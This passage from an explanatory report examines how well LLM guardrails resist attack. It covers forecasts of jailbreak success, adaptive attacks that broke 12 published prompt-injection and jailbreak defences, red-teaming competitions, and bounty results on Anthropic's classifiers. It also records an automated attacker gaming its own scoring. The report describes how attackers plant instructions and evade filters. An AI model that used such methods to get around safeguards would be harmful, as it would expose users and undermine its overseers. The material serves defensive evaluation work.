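Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to forecast results at 1,000, testing two models with three attack methods and two judges. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Compounding each request's own measured rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because any request with no successes in the first 100 attempts was forecast to have none in 1,000. This method therefore understates the danger, whereas compounding an average rate exaggerates it. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge, and that the forecast may change if the requests do.

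Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant at all. In his model, an attempt on a given request succeeds with average probability e^(−E), where E is a barrier that varies across requests roughly along a bell curve. The unbroken share is then the average, over all requests, of

exp(−N × e^(−E))

This curve gets steeper as N grows. Biroli measured an exponent of 0.1 at two attempts and more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. If he is right, a fixed power law makes a model look safer against long attacks than it is, which would fit the underestimates that Hughes and colleagues found.

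Biroli used data on up to 100 attempts to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. His forecasts for two small Qwen models were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the formula of Feng and colleagues. This is good evidence for his curve, although he tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. He assumes that every altered copy of a prompt is drawn independently and in the same way, so he excludes attacks that learn from earlier attempts.

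Biroli also found that long forecasts depend on the hardest request in the test set. Once an attack has broken nearly all of the 400 requests, the rest of the curve describes only the one or two that remain. A different test set could include a much harder request.

### Forecasting the worst input

For a public system, an average over requests may matter less than the single most effective prompt among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast how effective it would be. Instead of recording whether a prompt worked once, they estimated the probability p that it elicits a particular harmful output, and converted this into a score:

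ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher probabilities have higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. Under it, the share F of prompts with a score above ψ satisfies, for high scores,

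log F = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set F to 1/n and solved for ψ. The forecast −log p for the worst prompt is again a power law in n.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The large misses mostly concerned very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Still, 34% of the forecasts underestimated the risk,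 which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a chosen probability of eliciting a harmful keyword, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. In both cases, Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt their prompts to the model.

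*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with a narrower problem, the probability that one given prompt produces a harmful answer. It uses importance sampling, which means sampling from a different source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. The researchers alter the model to make it less safe, collect n answers from the altered version, and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

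(1/n) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under original model / probability under altered model)

With 500 samples from an altered model, this method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Under the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only give an upper bound of 0.6%. But the altered-model estimate leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the original might give and the altered model never produces, and it applies only to that prompt.

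### A new kind of attack has its own curve

These forecasts are useful as warnings. If a curve predicts that 10,000 attempts with a known method will succeed on most requests, a developer has reason to fix the system before anyone makes that many attempts. A forecast of few successes is much less informative, because it covers only the method that produced the data.

Feng and colleagues forecast that one attack program, given 1,000 attempts per request, would succeed on 74.3% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, and the measured figure was 75.2%. Another program succeeded on 99.97%, with the same model, requests and judge. A tester who knew only the first program would have forecast its success rate accurately but still badly underestimated what an attacker could do. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of attempts. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt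 but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Combining known methods can have the same effect. Using random alterations alone, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guardrails on 74% of requests. They needed 274 when they added another published technique.

More data from the old method would not have predicted either result. The constants in each formula summarise how often the old method's attempts succeed, and a new method can succeed with inputs that the old one would almost never generate. To put an upper limit on a new method's success rate, a formula would need an assumption about every method an attacker might use, and none of these formulas has one.

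## Why do defences that passed their tests keep being broken?

New methods keep appearing because anyone who wants to get past a defence has an incentive to study it and look for a method that works against it. A static test omits this process because it uses a fixed list of attacks, written before the defence or without regard to it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it.

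Suppose the email assistant's developer collects 1,000 published prompt injections, trains a filter on 800 of them and finds that it catches all of the other 200. By the rule of three, the filter misses fewer than about 1.5% of emails like those 200. But a stranger who knows about the filter will try to write an email unlike any of the 1,000, and the test included no such emails.

### What happened with image classifiers

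Computer scientists had already learned this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, can make a classifier label it wrongly. Attack programs find these changes using a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine new defences and found that seven interfered with the gradient. The classifiers could still be fooled, but the standard attack programs could no longer find the changes that fooled them. The researchers used programs that worked around the interference, and completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other.

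Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The successful attacks were tailored to each defence, so later developers couldn't just run a standard program and trust the result.

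### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr later repeated the exercise with language models, working with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025), describes attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

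The 12 defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, for example to mark which parts come from outside or to repeat the user's request after them. Training defences teach the model to ignore planted instructions or to stop producing harmful text. Filters are separate models that look for attacks. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent proposes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to outside text.

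Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways:

- A program that follows gradients, which they used on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model receives a score for each attempt and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This model could read how each defence worked.
- A program in which an LLM rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
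- A competition in which more than 500 people tried to win a share of $20,000 in prizes.

The table compares two kinds of attack on seven of the defences, tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. "Static" is the share of scenarios in which the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded, and "adaptive" is the share in which the rewriting program found an attack that worked. Nasr and colleagues measured both rates, and some of the static ones are well above zero.

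| Defence | Family | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
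| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Defences that rely on training did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time in the static test and 96% of the time with the rewriting program. Against Circuit Breakers, another training defence, reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 100% of the time on requests for harmful content. Data Sentinel, the other secret-knowledge defence, had missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests, which included some adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case.

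The static column for GPT-5 Mini is zero in every row, including the one with no defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed attack would therefore have seen a perfect result even if the defence did nothing.

The adaptive columns are more informative, and they show that some defences helped. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the program's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. But PIGuard also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

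Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they think developers should test defences against someone who uses considerable resources to break them. The rewriting program still often needed few attempts. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Those counts understate the effort, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate attacks at its highest reasoning setting.

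The 12 defences exclude designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these designs because no attack could have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore strong evidence against guardrails that depend on a model's judgement, but we can infer little from them about rules that ordinary software enforces.

### What a failed search shows

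When a search finds nothing, the defence may be strong or the search may be weak. The result looks the same either way.

In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search for attacks was sometimes too weak to find ones that worked. The rewriting program and the competitors attacked the same defended agents in 29 scenarios. The program broke 20 of them (69%), while the competitors together broke all 29. A tester who had only the program would have credited the defence with success in the other nine, when the program was just too limited to break it.

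The comparison is a little unfair to the program, which got one run at each scenario while many people made independent attempts. It did quite well against individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them. The third broke 75%. LLMs have improved a great deal since 2025, and a program will probably catch up with the crowd eventually, but a developer can't assume that one already has.

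Automated attackers also learn to exploit flaws in how they are scored. While attacking StruQ, another training defence, the reinforcement-learning model raised its score in a way that showed nothing meaningful about the defence. Such errors can make a defence look weaker than it is, but they can also make it look stronger by using up the search's budget on useless attempts.

A defence can withstand the attack that works best on unprotected models and still be broken by another. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with filters on its input and output. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far too many for most products. Three standard attacks all failed on a set of clearly dangerous requests, even though one had 40 tries at each. A new attack that targeted the filters and the model one at a time succeeded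 on 71% of the requests. Without the filters, the new attack did worse than the best standard one, so a tester who chose the strongest attack on the bare model would have reported a 0% success rate.

Tests can also stop too early. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a red-teaming exercise with a time limit can severely overestimate a system's security, and they criticise Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters, on these grounds. The same problem arises when developers release a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), researchers typically test defences against this with a fixed training budget, although an attacker can train for longer.

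### Bigger crowds

Public competitions are one way to get more time and more ideas. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held one for agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. In each of the 44 scenarios, participants tried to make the agent break a rule, such as one against showing a patient's medical records to somebody else.

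More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked as the agent's user and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent read. The gap was wider for forbidden actions than for forbidden text, with success rates of 4.2% for attacks as the user and 36.8% for planted instructions. An email assistant that acts on messages from strangers is exposed to planted instructions, the more successful kind of attack.

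The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With a single query per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition, so attacks developed on some models can work on others. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked somewhere, which makes the high rates less surprising. It is also now a static test, although the organisers plan to keep it private and add new attacks.

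A later competition produced lower attack success rates on newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contest was harder for attackers in one respect, because in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack from its user. The organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning before answering for most of the models.

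For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. The line didn't flatten, even for Claude Opus 4.5, as it would have if the participants had been running out of weaknesses to find. Some of the later successes may be small variations on earlier ones, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Still, nothing in this record suggests that another week of attacks would have failed.

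Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single planted message, because their attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. That is fair given how much the attackers knew, but more skilled or patient attackers might do better, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds by the same organisers up to August 2026 and a three-week public contest against agents in the form that companies deploy.

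### Newer models, and a figure that changed

Static attacks now do very badly against the best models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks were six published templates. In the adaptive attack, an uncensored open model revised its prompts in response to the target's replies. A third method reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply.

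| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive program | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

One "attempt" by the adaptive program can include many prompts, so it is fairer to compare the templates and the program by the share of requests on which they succeeded. Against Opus 4.8, the six templates together succeeded on at most 1% of requests, assuming each of their 80 successes was on a different request, while the adaptive program succeeded on 8.5%. For Fable 5, the figures are at most 0.2% for the templates and 5% for the program.

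A single rewording with no adaptation worked almost as well against Fable 5.1 as the full program did, and far better than it had against Fable 5. A developer who assumed that Fable 5's results also applied to Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong. The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5's advantage against the adaptive program can also be explained by its lower answer rate. In the matched comparison, it answered only 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among answered attempts, the program succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

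The study's first version, from June 2026, gave higher rates for the adaptive program: 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. The main change since then was in the judging. In June, an apparent success needed votes from two of three judge models, but one judge approved nearly everything, so in effect one more vote was enough. The newer version requires four votes out of five. With the adaptive program and the rewording combined, Opus 4.8's rate falls from 10.4% when one vote is enough to 1.4% when all five are required. Nobody has compared the judges' decisions with people's on a large sample. The judges also never saw attempts that the program had scored as failures, so the study may have missed some successes. The study tested only the text that models write and did not test agents' actions.

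### What a convincing search reports

A report that attackers failed to break a defence is useful only if it describes the attackers. Readers need to know who they were, how skilled they were, what they knew about the defence, and what feedback they got. They also need to know how many queries, how much computing power and how many working hours the attackers had, and whether anyone designed an attack specifically for that defence.

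The report should also show that the search could have succeeded. The simplest check is to run the same search on the same agent without the defence. The rewriting program broke every scenario on unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a failure against a defended version would have been evidence that the defence helped. It broke only 75% on unprotected GPT-5 Mini, so a 25% failure rate on that model is not evidence that a defence works. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a search that works without the defence may still be the wrong one for testing it, as the *STACK* experiment showed.

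A curve of successful attacks against attacker effort is more informative than a total. If the curve is still rising when the testing budget runs out, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. The test report should also explain how success was judged, give the success rate per attempt and per scenario, and name the version tested. It should state how much ordinary work the defence blocked, because a filter that rejects every email stops all emailed attacks but also blocks all legitimate email.

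### Do real attackers have it harder?

Defenders reasonably reply that real attackers don't get 800 free queries and a confidence score from the filter. Providers can monitor for abuse and ban accounts, attempts take time and money, and a stranger who plants text in an email may never learn how the agent reacted. Franco concedes that the study left out the monitoring and filters around commercial products, which would reduce attackers' success.

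Secrecy helped MELON a little on the model Llama 3.3 70B, where the rewriting program succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. In the human competition, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers therefore needed far more tries on average, and each try is a chance for the provider to notice. These comparisons are noisy, though. In the same competition, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with PromptGuard than without it.

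The cost of an attack can also differ greatly between products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. The estimates vary more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That would deter a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group that expects to steal more.

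Monitoring a system for attacks protects it less when attackers can practise elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks on their own imitation of a target system, then used them on the target without having queried it before. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time, down from 71% when the target could be queried, but a monitor on the target could not have detected the practice. The attacks from the 2025 competition also worked on models that their inventors had never interacted with.

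Bans do even less against prompt injection. An attacker who emails a planted instruction doesn't need an account with the assistant's provider, and the account that behaves suspiciously belongs to the victim. The attacker can practise by opening an account, sending the emails to their own assistant and watching what it does. Monitoring may detect this practice, but the attacker can then send a working message to thousands of people before anyone responds.

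Monitoring and bans are guardrails too, and a developer who relies on them can test them. To estimate the cost of a successful attack, testers could work through ordinary accounts, lose those accounts when the provider detects the attacks, and report how many accounts and how much money they used before their first success.

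## How long did the most heavily tested safeguards hold?

The best public record of what it takes to get past a guardrail comes from attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers have included paid red-teamers, members of the public and government testers.

The filters are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, rather than every jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a novice who wants to build such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A filter that occasionally lets one answer through could therefore still stop the novice.

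### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Other programs translate and reword them, disguise them with known jailbreak techniques and generate new attacks. The developer trains two LLM classifiers on this material to tell harmful text from harmless. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training material.

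The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If y = 1 stands for a harmful answer and t₁ to t_k are the tokens so far, the software stops the answer as soon as

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k) > threshold

Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The classifier has to score an answer before it is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it.

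### The first two tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with as much detail as that model.

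A software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the infrastructure rather than the classifier. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, since the classifier had worked, but an attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. In an automated test, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that its developers had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

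In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for seven days. Participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, and one of them found a fully universal jailbreak.

The public may have been better at finding jailbreaks than the invited red-teamers, or the prototype may have been stronger, but chance alone could also explain the difference in results. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, a search of 4,720 hours will still find none about 28% of the time. A single success is also a poor basis for estimating the average.

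### Four designs compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in January 2026, compares four versions of the company's classifier safeguards. The first is the 2025 design, which the paper calls the last generation. Its output classifier did not receive the user's question, so attackers could get answers that looked harmless out of context.

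Attacks of this kind make the model worse at its work. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive wrong answers without knowing it. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find another that reduces accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

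Their first fix was an exchange classifier, a single model that judges the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. A two-stage version reduced this by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. This is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

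z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each score is a log-odds, which is positive when the text is more likely harmful than not. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. An input that fools one is therefore less likely to fool the other, at least among attacks that people had already tried.

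Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. The test now had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
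|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large reduction in cost is well established, but the reduction in vulnerabilities found, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their main measure of robustness, is much less certain.

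### Is the production system really harder to break?

At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 high-risk finds. If each query has the same small chance of success, independently of the others, the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of one find or none is then

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A production system that was no better than the last generation would have produced a result this good about 12% of the time. The figure rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which comes from only 13 finds. This measure alone doesn't establish that the production system is harder to break.

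The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions. At the same rate, we would expect 1.1 such attacks in 198,000 queries, and would see none about a third of the time.

Combining the three newer systems strengthens the case for progress. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, while the older system had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally hard to break, a result this favourable to the newer ones would occur between 4% and 5% of the time.

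These calculations all overstate the strength of the evidence, because the queries aren't independent. One participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea and find several attacks once it works. The evidence behind each rate is closer to a few dozen people trying a few ideas each than to hundreds of thousands of separate trials.

The rules also changed between campaigns. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with the marking criteria. This probably made their work easier. But Anthropic also let them send queries without spending credits, which could increase the number of queries per find. It paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which could reduce the number of high-risk finds submitted. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then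 Sonnet 4.5. It's hard to say which systems these changes favor in the comparison.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the only vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest find against any other system. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The other times don't show steady progress either. The one attack on the exchange classifier that answered all eight questions took 100 hours, while high-risk finds against the two-stage system took 33 hours on average. Participants reported these times themselves, and the averages leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

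### The experts outside the bounty programme

Of the systems considered individually, the two-stage system has the strongest statistical evidence of improvement over the last generation. At the last generation's rates, there would have been only about a 5% chance of five or fewer high-risk finds, and about a 4% chance that no attack would get all eight questions answered.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many hours it took.

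The 569,000 queries are evidence of what the programme's participants could do for the money on offer. A different group of attackers got a different result, which matters more than any of the probabilities above. Cunningham and colleagues report no such break of the production system. They thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions", without saying which, so it is unclear whether the same experts failed to break the production system or never attacked it.

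In February 2026 AISI reported that its automated search had broken deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's, using hundreds of thousands of queries. That number does not reflect the time AISI's researchers spent developing the method, or the account bans an ordinary attacker would have had to evade.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer system.

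That is a big improvement, and the measure is more useful than a count of failed queries because it captures the attacker's effort directly. The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI found that protection varies greatly between developers and between kinds of request. It also notes that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

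AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Once the expert had found an attack, it worked about as well on the newer system as on the older one. The extra work of finding an attack on the newer system therefore has to be done only once, and anyone who gets a copy of the attack has much less work to do.

### Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model this capable that it made available to the general public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with added classifiers. When these detect a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic considered a general release acceptable because of these safeguards, so their strength mattered more than in earlier launches.

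Anthropic reported on its launch page that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak every 333 hours, or about two weeks' work for a team of four.

According to the same page, outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks "so far", but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely. To support this, it began keeping 30 days of traffic from its most capable models. The launch claim was therefore about cost and detection, though someone who read only the figure of 1,000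 hours could easily have thought it was stronger.

Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This was a static test, and in Franco's study static tests poorly predicted how this model fares against an adaptive program.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic disputed the claim.

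The second claim came from researchers at Amazon, who reported a way of getting cybersecurity help from Fable 5. The US government responded with export controls. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple, worked with other models too and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

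Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". This suggests that the technique worked to some extent, since Anthropic would otherwise have had little to block. Its severity is still disputed, and neither episode established that anyone had a universal jailbreak.

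At a 99% block rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about when it built the classifier.

It is hard to say how long Fable 5's safeguards held, partly because they kept changing. At launch, the classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were too broad. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology.

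The change made Fable 5 more useful to biologists, but it also required the classifiers to separate dangerous biology from the rest, which is harder than recognising the subject and blocking nearly all of it. Any tests of the broad filter in June are therefore weak evidence about the narrower one in August.

### From "no universal jailbreaks" to a pause

The disagreement over the Amazon report was partly about what counts as a serious break. Anthropic later published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, saying that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe it. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

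Anthropic later said it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Its launch statement in June described a search and gave its length. The later statement gives no hours and doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, including some that an outsider might call serious. It could still be a better description of what matters, because a technique that unlocks one minor task shouldn't count the same as one that removes all the safeguards. But readers can't judge it without knowing how hard Anthropic looked, and Anthropic decides which findings are critical.

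On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

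A more capable model can do more harm each time someone gets past its filters, and attackers will spend more to get past them. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find, FAR.AI's lower estimate for Fable 5, might be too expensive for attackers of one model but worth the money on the next. Safeguards therefore have to get stronger with each more capable model, even if nobody discovers a better attack, so the pause doesn't mean that the classifiers had become worse.

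In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. He was also arguing for new legislation, so the announcement served a purpose beyond describing the filters. But it delayed products that Anthropic wanted to sell, which makes his judgement that the classifiers weren't good enough more credible than a clean test result in a launch announcement.

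## Do mathematical proofs show that every guardrail can be broken?

Anthropic's view that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks comes from experience. Some researchers have instead tried to prove mathematically that guardrails must fail. Unlike a series of attacks, a proof could cover every guardrail that anyone will ever build, but only if real guardrails fit its definitions and assumptions.

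One such proof, by Vassilev, made headlines in June 2026, a month after it appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. His employer, NIST, announced that for any AI system, some prompt will defeat its guardrails, and an attacker only has to find it.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine can check its proofs, then some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Gregory Chaitin later found a version of this result about the length of computer programs, which Vassilev adapts to prompts.

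He starts with a policy and defines Γ as the set of all prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Γ is infinite, he argues, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. He also defines a checker C(T, p), a program that returns 1 only if p is a valid proof of the statement T. His theorem is that every such checker leaves some true statement about the blocked prompts unproved. The statement he uses is

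"every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n"

where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number of bits. A short program can print a million zeros, because they follow a pattern. Most long strings have no pattern, so a program that prints one has to be about as long as the string itself. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string. Since Γ is infinite, the statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

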